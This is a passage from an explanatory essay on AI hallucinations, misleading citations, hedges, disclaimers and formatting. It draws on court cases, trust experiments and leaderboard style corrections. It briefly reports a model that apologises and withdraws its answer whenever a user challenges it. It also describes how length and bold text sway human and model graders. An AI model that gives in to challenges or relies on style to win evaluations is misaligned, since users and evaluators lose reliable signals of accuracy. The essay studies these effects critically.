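Evaluators also can't judge whether a statement is false until they decide how readers will understand it. For ambiguous statements, Evans and colleagues suggest scoring each interpretation's accuracy and weighting it by how likely a listener is to adopt it. Suppose 80% of readers take "It will reopen in 2027" as a firm schedule, which evaluators score at 0.3 out of 1, and 20% take it as a plan, which scores 1. The statement then scores 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.44. "The council hopes to reopen it in 2027" would score close to 1, so even a rule that covers only falsehoods would favor the second wording.

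But no rule about falsehoods will catch claim 3, where only the link is wrong.

### Whether a hedge changes the claim

Someone could also object that presentation and content are harder to separate than the argument assumes. "Repairs may cost £4 million" is a weaker claim than "repairs will cost £4 million", and it could be true when the stronger one is false. If hedging replaces one claim with another, the hedged and unhedged answers don't contain the same falsehood.

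How much a hedge changes a claim depends on the hedge. Evans and colleagues discuss the sentence "I think the sun is bright today" and suggest that evaluators could treat it as a claim about the sun unless the system clearly rules out that reading. By the same approach, "I'm not sure, but I think the repairs will cost £4 million" still contains the wrong figure, though with a warning. They also distinguish probability from confidence. A system that claimed to have weighed all the evidence and put the chance of God's existence at exactly 72% would be speaking very confidently. An unconfident statement, in their sense, encourages the listener to look for information elsewhere.

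Formatting raises fewer difficulties, since deleting the link from claim 3 leaves the claim about the cracks exactly as it was.

Changing a model's wording can be hard. Yona and colleagues point out that a training example with the reply "I don't know" teaches the model to understate its abilities if it could have answered correctly. A fixed set of examples can't reflect changes in what the model can answer correctly as training proceeds. Users may also dislike constant hedging, and Yona and colleagues recommend marking only the doubtful part of an answer, such as one date or one line of code. In the Elmford answer, the model could add a few words of doubt next to the repair bill.

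### When the harm falls on someone else

Suppose the Elmford answer also falsely said that the engineer "may have taken money from a contractor". With the belief rates from the earlier example, the hedge would reduce the number of readers who believe the accusation from 800 to 400 in every 1,000, but that many believers could still harm her. Readers who don't believe it might also act on it. For example, a council choosing between two engineers might avoid her because of a slight suspicion. She didn't ask the question, may never see the answer and isn't the one deciding how much to trust it.

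This is a good reason to claim only that *much* of the harm comes from belief. The hedge reduces the harm to her, but so much harm remains that the model should have left the accusation out unless it had a source. Abstaining is usually better than hedging when an accusation is against a named person.

Developers may also have legal reasons for caution. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), defamation law typically requires at least negligence, and a model's creator will be liable when a defective product design leads to a defamatory statement. Lawyers could presumably argue that a system is defective if it states accusations as fact when a better design would have withheld them.

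### Readers' duty to check

If different wording would have prompted the shopkeeper to call the council before signing the lease, then presentation contributed to the loss of her money. Perhaps readers should check what matters to them, and she could reasonably have been expected to call anyway, but the argument is about what causes harm, not who is to blame.

Readers also use presentation to decide what to check. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes how people treat tone, fluency and length as shortcuts for expertise, especially when they are short of time. Measuring how strongly this affects belief takes experiments, but good signals would clearly save readers work. In the last row of the table, a reader who checked only the 170 hedged answers would find 80 of the 100 falsehoods, while one who checked 170 answers at random would find about 17. A bad signal, like the link on claim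 4, has the opposite effect.

Readers can also question the model. Evans and colleagues suggest asking, for example, whether a day of independent research would significantly change the reader's mind. This works only if the model answers truthfully and the reader thinks to ask. In one of DeVilling's examples, a model gave the current time in Tokyo as 3:47 PM, then apologised and agreed when the user pointed out that it had no real-time access. But the user already knew what was wrong. A model that apologises whenever someone challenges it might also withdraw a correct answer, so the reader learns very little from its apology.

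### Whether a general disclaimer is enough

Many AI products carry a notice that they can make mistakes. Developers still need to match the wording of each claim to its evidence, because a general disclaimer, like hedging everything, applies equally to the bridge's opening date and the wrong repair bill. The essay *New sources of inaccuracy?* adds that the effect of small disclaimers on public trust is unknown. Three disputes show what warnings can do and how much their form matters.

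#### Walters v. OpenAI

A journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), the summary falsely stated that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, of fraud and embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Gwinnett County, Georgia. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

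Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that defamation in Georgia requires a statement that people could reasonably understand "as describing actual facts about the plaintiff". Cason decided that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact. She noted that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it "can and does sometimes provide factually inaccurate information", according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025). Riehl also already knew about the lawsuit and had seen ChatGPT make mistakes. He established within an hour and a half that the summary was wrong.

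Walters would have lost even without the warnings, because as a public figure he had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Mealey's' *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025) reports that the judge thought he could not do so. The statement of facts in OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) opens with a section on Walters as a nationally known public figure. In January 2024 the court had refused to dismiss the case, according to a later filing in Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025), but that meant only that the case could continue.

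The ruling offers only limited support for general disclaimers. An employer who received the same summary while checking a job applicant might know nothing about the lawsuit and have little experience of ChatGPT's errors. A private citizen who sued would not usually have to prove actual malice. The ruling also came from a county trial court, so it doesn't bind other courts. The judge's reasoning supports part of the argument about presentation, because she treated the warnings as relevant to whether a reader would take the false statement as fact.

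#### Apple's summaries of BBC news

Apple's dispute with the BBC involved a much shorter text, and readers had less context for judging it. In December 2024, iPhones displayed the alert "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" as a summary of BBC News. Mangione, who was accused of killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had not shot himself. According to T3's *Apple Intelligence news notification summaries have been suspended*, the BBC's headline had described an "angry outburst outside court". The same feature reduced a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu to "Netanyahu arrested" (Willison, 2024).

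After the BBC complained, Apple promised to make it clearer when its software had summarised a notification. It released the changes in a test version of its iPhone software in January 2025. Android Authority reported that they included a prominent "Beta" label and setup pages that warned about mistakes. Apple also added a message in the settings that summaries "may contain errors" and italicised summaries on the lock screen, according to Thurrott's *New iOS 18.3 Beta Tweaks Apple Intelligence Notification Summaries*. It temporarily switched off summaries for news and entertainment apps, according to iDownloadBlog's *Apple has temporarily disabled notification summaries for news and entertainment*.

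Italics on every summary can't show which summary is wrong, but they do address another fault in the alert, which presented Apple's words as the BBC's. A reader who knows what the italics mean can tell that the BBC didn't write the sentence. But italics have many other uses, and someone glancing at a locked phone may not remember a warning from a setup page. The false alert was also only four words long, which left little room for a hedge. By switching off news summaries, Apple treated the new labels as insufficient for news, at least for the time being.

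#### Health warnings in Google's AI Overviews

In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported that Google's AI Overviews contained misleading health advice. One overview contained a warning against fatty food for people with pancreatic cancer. According to specialists, doctors normally recommend the reverse, and patients who followed the overview might be more likely to die (Health Tech World, *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals*, 2026). Google disputed the findings, telling the newspaper that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that the overviews linked to reputable sources and included recommendations to seek expert advice (Search Engine Journal). Google then removed overviews for certain medical searches but would not comment on individual removals (Storyboard18, *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation*,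 2026).

The next month, Andrew Gregory reported in the *Guardian* on where Google put its warnings. The Irish Examiner reprinted his article as *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*. Gregory found no disclaimer in the medical advice that users saw first. The disclaimer appeared only if they clicked "Show more", at the end of the longer text and in a smaller, lighter font. It included advice to consult a professional and a warning that "AI responses may include mistakes". Google did not deny this, but replied that the overviews often recommend seeking medical attention in the summary itself "when appropriate".

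Google's reply has some merit, because advice to see a doctor about a particular symptom appears where the risk is, which makes it more useful than a standard notice. But the system has to detect when such advice is appropriate, and one that tells cancer patients to eat the opposite of what they should may also fail to detect the danger.

Health is also the subject where a general disclaimer is easiest to defend. In the earlier example, hedging every answer was worthwhile only if believing a false answer did more than nine times as much harm as disbelieving a true one. That seems plausible for advice that could shorten a cancer patient's life, especially if a patient who doubts good advice just asks a doctor to confirm it. It is less plausible for a correct instruction to go to hospital at once, because doubt could cause a dangerous delay.

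The calculation also relied on the hedge halving belief, but a warning can't do that if readers never see it. Sonali Sharma, a researcher at Stanford, told the *Guardian* that an apparently complete answer at the top of the page reassures people and discourages them from clicking "Show more". Tom Bishop of Anthony Nolan, a blood cancer charity, wanted the disclaimer to come first, ideally in the same size type as the advice. Google could make both changes without altering the advice.

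## What experiments show about readers' belief

The argument about harm assumes that presentation affects whether readers believe a statement or check it. Researchers can test this by showing people the same words in different forms and comparing how much they trust each version.

A change in trust can be good or bad. Suppose readers rate the accuracy of the Elmford answer's true claims at 5 out of 7 and its false ones at 4. If a label lowers both ratings by a point, readers are warier but no better at telling true from false. They do get better at it if the label lowers only the rating of the false claims, to 3. Most of the experiments measured trust alone, so they can show that presentation affects trust but usually not whether readers were better informed as a result.

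### Links

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports the largest experiment. In March and April 2024, 4,927 American adults each read nine answers from Google's AI Overviews on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Everyone read the same wording, but six groups of about 820 people saw it in different forms. One group saw plain text and another saw it with clickable links. The other four saw it with coloured highlights, with a figure for how many users had found it helpful, after an explanation of the system, or in the format of an ordinary search result. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer seemed. The trust score is the average of these ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, with bias reversed.

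Links raised trust by 0.091 points, about 1.5% of the scale's range. The main analysis makes this result look more certain than it is, because its standard errors are calculated as if each person's nine ratings came from nine different people. Li and Aral also reshuffled the group assignments 500 times, and a difference that large appeared by chance 3% of the time, so this small effect is probably real.

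Readers trusted answers with a bad link about as much as answers with good links. Each person in the links group saw some answers in which the researchers had replaced one link with a bad one. These answers scored 0.021 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment doesn't show that readers would trust a wholly invented source list as much, because the researchers replaced only one link per answer. In five of the seven altered answers, the bad link was broken. In the other two, it opened a working page on something else, like the link on claim 3 of the Elmford answer. For those two, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.14 points to a gain of 0.12, a range too wide to show whether readers noticed.

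Higher trust does harm only when the answer is wrong, and two of the nine answers contained errors that Google's system had made on its own. The answer about fighting inflation included remedies for deflation, such as higher government spending and lower taxes, and cited an article about deflation. Links significantly raised trust in this answer, even though the link to that article could have alerted readers to the mistake. The other faulty answer gave the wrong age range for a vaccine booster, and links had no significant effect on trust in it. The inflation result is the experiment's most direct evidence of misplaced trust, but it is weak evidence because it comes from a single topic.

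Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. Different groups got answers with zero, one or five citations. Some groups' citations linked to pages that a Google search had found for the answer, while others' were random links from earlier participants' questions. Each citation appeared as a number, and participants saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over it.

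Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so most of the increase came with the first citation. In a regression that also controlled for participants' backgrounds, relevant citations raised trust by 0.394 points and random ones by about 0.13. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but their only direct comparison does not confirm this. Answers with random citations that someone had checked averaged 7.55, slightly below answers with no citations, and that difference could be due to chance.

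The penalty for random citations is puzzling because participants moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, and in the others a random citation looked exactly like a relevant one. If the penalty came only from the answers people checked, trust in those would have had to fall by about 2.7 points, but the average for checked random citations was 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for answers with citations. Different people saw the two kinds of citation, with roughly 100 in each group, so some of the penalty may reflect chance differences between the groups.

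Votes from ordinary use point the same way as the two experiments. In Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, users typed in their own questions, saw answers from two unnamed models with web search, and voted for the one they preferred. The study collected over 12,000 votes between March and May 2025. It estimates how features of the answers relate to the votes with a formula of this kind:

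P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* + β*d*))

Here *a* and *b* are the two models' general strengths, *d* is the difference between their answers on some feature, such as the number of citations, and β is how strongly that feature is associated with winning. If the models are equally strong and their answers don't differ on the feature, each wins half the time.

For about 800 conversations, a language model judged whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. β was 0.29 for the number of supporting citations and 0.27 for the number of irrelevant ones. Between equally strong models, a lead of one unit in either count, on the study's normalised scale, would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect. Voters slightly favoured answers that cited technology sites and blogs, and slightly disfavoured those that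 cited Wikipedia, perhaps because its articles are broad and often lag behind the news.

Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational. The text was not held constant, so an answer with more irrelevant citations may also cover more ground. Votes don't measure belief either, because someone might prefer the answer with more links just to have more to read. The votes therefore support the effect, but the experiments are better evidence for it.

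Links can also encourage checking, which would offset some of the harm from unearned trust. In Li and Aral's experiment, people with links spent about six seconds longer on each answer and clicked slightly more often, but showed no sign of noticing the bad links. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 59 of the 101 people who saw five citations moved the mouse over at least one, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw one. Five citations prompted more checking than one but did not noticeably increase trust, although people are also more likely to move the mouse over one of five numbers by accident. People who checked gave lower ratings, possibly because doubt had made them check. Seeing a random citation did not lower their trust in later answers.

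### Length and wording

Length can also make an answer seem better founded. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports experiments in which people judged a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. This suggests that adding three sentences on how engineers estimate repair costs would make the Elmford figure of £4 million more believable, though it would still be wrong.

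In the Search Arena votes, answer length had a coefficient (β) of 0.334, compared with 0.209 for the number of citations. The coefficient for length was only 0.156 for simple factual questions, where users seem to have less patience for long answers. Voters may have preferred long answers partly because those answers contained more useful information, so the experiments are better evidence than the votes that length alone can mislead.

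The same experiments tested a remedy. They distinguish two gaps between readers and the model:

- The *calibration gap* is the difference between how confident readers are in the answers and how confident the model is. If readers are 80% confident on average and the model is 60% confident, the gap is 20 percentage points.
- The *discrimination gap* is the difference between how well readers and the model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

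Readers tended to overestimate the model's accuracy when they saw its default explanations. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, both gaps narrowed.

The second gap, the discrimination gap, matters more here. Putting the same hedge on every answer could narrow the first gap, but narrowing the second requires wording that differs between answers. This is experimental support for hedging the answers that are more likely to be wrong, which also did better than hedging everything in the previous section's calculation. However, such wording would make the model's confident errors more convincing.

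### Colouring doubtful passages

Colour can mark doubt without adding words. Li and Aral showed one group text with coloured highlights and no links. Green meant that Google had probably found similar content elsewhere, and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. The researchers chose which passages to highlight themselves, and marked a claim orange if they had confirmed that evidence online conflicted with it.

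Highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points on average. Participants saw some answers with both colours and others with orange alone, and trust was 0.338 points lower with orange alone. If people saw each version about half the time, orange alone lowered trust by about 0.33 points and the two colours together left it almost unchanged, although Li and Aral describe both as reducing trust.

Lower trust might have been the right response to answers with disputed claims. But participants rated each answer as a whole, so we can't tell whether they doubted the orange sentences and still believed the green ones. They also spent about five seconds less on each answer than people who saw plain text. This is slight evidence against the idea that marks of doubt make people look more closely, although this group had no links to follow.

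Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025), in *Highlight All the Phrases*, found that colour-coding answers by reliability raised readers' trust. They ran two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees. In the first, participants read an answer about which films Beyoncé had starred in, next to a source text that they were told to treat as accurate. About half of the answer was wrong. Participants rated the plain answer first, then six marked-up versions in three styles. One style coloured everything on a scale from red for doubtful to green for reliable, another coloured only the doubtful parts, and the third used numerical scores. Each style had one version that marked whole phrases and one that marked single terms.

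Participants' favourite version had every phrase coloured. It raised trust on a seven-point scale from 2.63 to 3.31 in the first experiment and from 2.75 to 3.67 in the second, which used a medical question and one about human resources. In the first experiment, participants also found it easier to judge the answer's accuracy with the phrases coloured (4.74 against 4.29). In the second, colouring the phrases did not make this significantly easier, and colouring every term made it harder, perhaps because the text had more marks in it.

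Colouring a half-wrong answer raised people's trust ratings, but they were rating the AI system that had produced the answer. The increase may be reasonable, because someone who sees a system flag its own mistakes has good reason to trust the system more and the red phrases less. Do and colleagues asked how accurate the answer seemed only for the plain version, so their ratings can't show whether participants did both. The different questions could also explain why colour lowered trust in one study and raised it in the other. Another possible reason is that everyone in the IBM experiments saw the plain version first, with the source beside it, and most had already concluded that the answer was inaccurate.

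Do and colleagues see some evidence that colour brought trust closer to what the answer deserved. The few participants who had rated the plain answer as accurate (17 in the first experiment and 13 in the second) lowered their trust after seeing the colours, while the others raised theirs. Some of this change would probably have happened without the colours, because people who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more moderate one the next time.

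The colours were also more reliable than a real product's would be, because the researchers set the scores by hand in the first experiment and calculated them from a correct version of the answer in the second. Automatic checkers don't have a correct version to compare with, and the detection models described earlier often labelled factual errors as free of hallucination. If a checker coloured the £4 million repair bill green, the colour would mislead readers in much the same way as the link on claim 4.

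### Warnings and other labels

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested whether a warning helps people tell true from false. They had GPT-3.5 write three answers to each of 54 general questions: a genuine one, one with a minor hallucination and one with a major hallucination. When the question was what colour the sun is when seen from space, the genuine answer was white. The answer with a minor hallucination said "a pale violet hue", and the one with a major hallucination said the colour was a secret of the space agencies and then said it was neon green.

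In January 2024, 419 American participants each rated 18 answers, six each of three kinds, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). For about half of the participants, every answer came with a warning that it "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

| Average accuracy rating | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine answer | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Minor hallucination | 3.29 | 3.13 |
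| Major hallucination | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered the ratings of both minor and major hallucinations without measurably lowering those of genuine answers. Participants recognised 32% of minor hallucinations with the warning and 25% without it. For major ones, the figures were 57% and 48%. The gains were modest, and participants still missed most of the minor hallucinations.

This is better than one would expect from a general disclaimer. The warning probably prompted people to compare each answer with what they already knew. A violet sun sounds wrong to most adults, and phrases like "closely guarded secret" are a further hint. But a reader who knows nothing about the Elmford bridge has no more reason to doubt the £4 million repair bill than to doubt that the bridge closed in March 2024, so a general warning would probably lower trust in both claims or neither.

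The warning also appeared with every answer, whereas the health disclaimer in Google's AI Overviews appeared only after a click. Li and Aral had one group first read a short text, adapted from Google's own, that explained how the system worked and listed its strengths and weaknesses. The text had no effect on trust overall, but it made participants without a college degree more willing to share the answers, possibly because it covered the safeguards at greater length than the risks.

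Changing readers' beliefs did not always change their behavior. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, the warning made participants click "dislike" on false answers more often, but they "liked" and shared them about as much as before.

Readers also respond to labels that contain no information about the answer. Li and Aral told one group that a certain percentage of users had found AI answers on the topic helpful, but chose that percentage at random. Percentages between 5 and 35 lowered trust by 0.213 points compared with percentages between 65 and 95, which is more than twice the effect of adding links.

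The label "AI" had less effect on trust than the study's summary suggests. When Li and Aral presented the same text as an ordinary search result and told people that AI had not written it, trust rose by 0.043 points, but a difference that large appeared in 27% of the reshuffles in the reshuffling test. Willingness to share the answer with a friend rose more clearly, by 0.141 points.

### Headings, lists and quotation marks

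None of these studies isolated the effect of headings, bullet points, bold type or tables. The ordinary-search version in Li and Aral's experiment changed the layout, but it also changed the label.

The Search Arena study gives a hint that layout may affect which answers users prefer. In 544 comparisons, users chose between answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search. The researchers hid the citations so they would not sway the vote. For requests to edit or process text, users leaned towards the version without search, which often used lists and headings, and Miroyan and colleagues suggest that presentation may have played a part. The preference was not statistically significant at the 5% level, and the two versions also differed in content.

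None of the experiments tested the effect of quotation marks either. Readers probably trust an engineer's exact words more than a paraphrase, but these results don't show how much more, or whether a false quotation like the one in claim 5 makes the rest of an answer more believable. Some answers are also criticized for imitating the look of a news article, but the experiments didn't test whether that affects readers' belief.

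### What this means for the argument about harm

The results mostly support the second premise of the argument, that presentation affects whether readers believe a statement or check it. The evidence is good for links, the length of explanations, wording that reflects confidence, and warnings next to an answer. Coloured text also changed trust, but raised it in some experiments and lowered it in others. The evidence on checking is weaker, because links prompted only a little checking and highlights prompted no measured checking.

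The third premise, that a developer can change how a claim is presented without changing the claim, is true of links, colours and warnings, because the researchers varied these while keeping the claims the same. They tested the first premise least. No participant had to act on an answer by, for example, signing a lease or choosing a treatment. The closest thing to an action that the researchers measured was sharing, and people kept sharing false answers even after a warning had made them more doubtful.

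The effects were also much smaller than in the earlier calculation, which assumed that a hedge would cut belief from 80% to 40%. With the warning, the share of major hallucinations that people failed to recognise fell from about 52% to 43%. A developer who relied on a measure of that strength would prevent some false beliefs but leave most in place.

Only two of the measures clearly helped readers tell true from false. The warning helped when readers had some relevant knowledge, and wording that reflected the model's confidence also helped. For an obscure fact such as the Elmford repair bill, wording that reflects confidence looks more promising, provided there is some sign within the model that its figure may be wrong.

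## Errors that fall into more than one category

An invented quotation can still correctly report the view of the person it is attributed to, and a reference can list the wrong authors but include a working link. Such errors seem to belong to two categories, so they test whether truth, citation and presentation are separate. The table lists four such cases, each treated as an answer with a single claim.

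| | Is the claim true? | Does the source exist? | Is its description right? | Does it support the claim? | Does the form mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented quotation, real view | Yes, by its meaning | Yes | Yes | Yes, by its meaning | Yes |
| Correct answer, non-existent source | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Falsehood stated with doubt | No | It cites none | – | – | No |
| Real source, wrong title and authors | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, until someone opens it |

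Claim 5 of the Elmford answer is an invented quotation, though the engineer really holds the view it expresses. If someone deletes only the quotation marks, an evaluator who judges the claim by its meaning will give the same scores as before, 83% for factual precision and 50% for citation recall. An evaluator who requires quotations to match the source's exact words will raise both scores, because the sentence is now a fair paraphrase. Only a separate count of faulty quotations improves with both evaluators.

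Checking sources can also miss this fault, because an applicable case may not contain the words quoted from it. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* describes a motion that the lawyer Jason Greaves drafted with Claude. Greaves told the judge that he had reviewed the cited cases "generally to confirm their applicability".

If the link on claim 2 led to an invented page, the claim that the bridge closed in March 2024 would still be true, so factual precision would stay at 83%, but citation recall would fall from 3/6 to 2/6 and citation precision from 3/8 to 2/8. A federal court in Minnesota considered a similar fault in *Kohls v. Ellison*, where an expert witness had used an AI tool to help draft a sworn declaration. The declaration cited two academic articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. According to Concord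 Music Group's *Publishers' Response to Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), the judge accepted that the expert's propositions might be "substantively accurate" but held that the fake citations destroyed his credibility. Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025) reports that the court excluded his testimony entirely. A reader who finds one invented source in a chatbot's answer has a similar reason to doubt its other links.

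The guess from the first section, "I found no figure for the repairs. My guess, without a source, is about £4 million," is a falsehood stated with doubt. If it replaces claim 4 and the evaluator treats it as one claim, factual precision and citation recall don't change, because the figure is still wrong and unsupported. Citation precision rises from 3/8 to 3/7, but only because the answer has one fewer bad link. None of the three scores reflects the added warning, although HalluScore would stop counting the figure as a hallucination. The warning also has to be true. If the model had already read the page that gives £14 million, "I found no figure" would be a second falsehood.

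### The citation in Concord v. Anthropic

In 2025, lawyers for Anthropic filed a real article under a false title and the wrong authors' names. Music publishers had sued the company in October 2023 and wanted to know how often people asked Claude for song lyrics. The court ordered Anthropic to hand over a representative sample of conversations, and the two sides disagreed about its size. Chen (2025), in *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal*, calculated it with a standard formula, which can be written as

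n = Z² · (1 − p) / (p · E²)

where n is the number of conversations, p is the share that involve lyrics, E is the relative margin of error and Z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, proposed a margin of 25%. If 0.006% of conversations involved lyrics, that would require about 1 million of them. The publishers wanted a margin of 5%, which would require 25 times as many.

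Chen wrote that statisticians widely accept the 25% margin for extremely rare events and that peer-reviewed research supports it. A footnote gave three sources. The first, "A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data", was listed with two authors, a journal, a volume, page numbers, a year and a link, but no such article exists. At a hearing on 13 May, the publishers' lawyer told the court that the citation looked like an AI hallucination and that the supposed authors had never worked together. According to Law360's *Did AI Co. Anthropic's Expert Cite AI-Hallucinated Study?*, one of Anthropic's lawyers looked up the declaration and suggested that the study might be real but have the wrong names on it, which would be only a citation error.

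Two days later, Dukanovic (2025) explained in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* that another lawyer at her firm, Latham & Watkins, had used Google to find a real article, "Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events" by Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke. Dukanovic gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted legal citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors. The legal team opened the link, checked the article against Chen's statement and corrected the volume and page numbers, but didn't notice the wrong title and authors. They also missed two smaller errors from the same formatting. In one, the company Windward Environmental had become "Lower Windward Environmental", perhaps because the title of its report began with "Lower Duwamish Waterway".

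Dukanovic called this "an honest citation mistake". The publishers called it a fabrication and also disputed whether the real article supported Chen. McGrath and Burke recommend margins between 10% and 50%, which the publishers said did not make 25% a settled standard. The publishers had a point about the wording, because a recommended range that includes 25% supports calling that margin reasonable but only weakly supports calling it "widely accepted".

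In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025), issued on 23 May, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen called the citation "a plain and simple AI hallucination". But she found the matter less serious than it had first appeared, because the article existed, the link was right and a person had found it. She struck out only the paragraph with the footnote, but noted that the error undermined the credibility of the whole declaration. She chose a margin of about 11.3% and a sample of 5 million. The publishers' expert had accepted margins of up to 25%, so Chen's figure was defensible despite the faulty citation.

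Correcting the title and authors would have changed only the score for describing sources. The claim about the margin would have been just as true, and the article would have supported it just as well. The judge's word, "hallucination", still fits because Claude presented as fact a title that belongs to no article. The citation was therefore both a hallucination and a citation error, though one correction would have removed both.

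Dukanovic also explained that Chen's view came from her existing knowledge and that the lawyers had looked for the article as additional support. Wallat and colleagues would call a model's citation unfaithful if it were added in this way. The court did not object to the lawyers doing this.

### Whether quotation marks are just another claim

The Concord citation suggests an objection to separating hallucination from misleading presentation. Misleading formatting may only be hallucination about where a statement came from. A model that puts words in quotation marks claims that they are the source's exact words, and a model that links to a page claims that the page supports the statement. If either claim is false, the model has presented something false as fact, which is what hallucination means.

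This is largely right for quotation marks and links. An evaluator can write out the assertions they imply and check them like any others. The Elmford answer then contains 15 statements: its six claims, one for each of the eight links, and one that the engineer used the exact words quoted. Five of the claims are true if the evaluator judges claim 5 by its meaning and accepts the forecast. Three of the link statements are true, and the statement about the engineer's exact words is false. The answer scores 8 out of 15, or 53%, compared with 83% for the claims alone.

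Even within one larger category, the evaluator still has to check "the piers had cracks" and "this page mentions cracks" separately, because one is true and the other false. Merging the two kinds of statement also hides what needs fixing, since a score of 53% could come from a model that gets facts wrong or from one that attaches useless links to correct facts.

The objection is weaker for a group of links. If the three pages linked for claim 1 all confirmed the date but had copied it from one press release, each link would pass a check on its own, but the row would still look like three independent confirmations.

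Most layout and tone can't be translated into claims that an answer's sources could confirm or refute. Bold text might imply that a phrase is important, which no document could refute. A flat tone might imply that the model is at least 90% sure, but checking that would take the model's own confidence score or its record over many similar answers. A loading delay isn't true or false, so no list of claims would include it, but it may affect which answer users prefer. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which analyses users' votes between pairs of answers, found that people tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may associate the wait with more thorough work, though it can't rule out other explanations.

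### How formatting can distort an evaluation

Anything that sways readers can also sway the people who grade answers. Chatbot Arena, a public site, ranks models by votes like those in the Search Arena study. In August 2024 LMSYS, the group behind it, tried to explain why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction called style control, which uses the same kind of formula as the Search Arena analysis:

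1. For each vote, count the tokens (words or parts of words), headings, bold phrases and lists in both answers.
2. Turn each pair of counts into a relative difference, (A − B)/(A + B), and put the differences on a common scale.
3. Find the model strengths and the style weights that together best predict the votes.
4. Rank the models by strength alone.

The relative difference reflects how noticeable a gap in length is. It is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

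LMSYS found a weight of 0.249 for length and at most 0.031 for each of the other features. If two models were equally strong, the one whose answers were longer by one unit on the common scale would win about 56% of the votes. An ordinary ranking would count those extra wins as strength. Style control can attribute them to length, because each model's answers vary in length from one vote to the next. With this correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

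Style control became the leaderboard's default view in May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), and LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and emotional tone. Scale AI uses a version of it for its own leaderboard. Its users preferred an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the competing one only 20% of the time, and an answer 2,000 tokens longer 67% of the time. After Scale AI controlled for length, formatting and loading time, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth. OpenAI's o3, which often returned text without formatting, rose from ninth to fifth when Scale AI controlled for formatting alone.

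The largest recent analysis covers 137,293 French votes on Compar:IA, a site run by the French government. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) found that an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning. When they also controlled for length and features of the language, the figure fell to 11%, a seemingly small effect that would raise an even chance of winning to about 53%. The full correction still moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking, including gpt-oss-120b, which fell 48.

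It is less clear whether the corrected ranking is better. Correcting for length removes credit for useful detail as well as for padding. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with outside benchmarks and did not find that the corrected ones measured capability better. They recommend publishing both versions together, which seems sensible because readers can at least see from a large gap that a model's rank depends on how its answers look.

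Style control also doesn't distinguish honest formatting from misleading formatting. It adjusts for a bold phrase in the same way whether the phrase is a correct date or an invented quotation. The four features that LMSYS controls for don't include links or quotation marks. The adjusted ranking is still based on voters' preferences, so a model could rank first with answers that people like but that contain errors.

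Language models that grade answers have similar problems. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that these models' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave deliberately flawed answers to crowd workers, experts and language models, and found a bias in how evaluators rated answers with factual errors. A grader that compares a short reply with a known answer, as in SimpleQA, is less likely to show such bias than one that rates the quality of a whole answer.

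### How specialists sort errors

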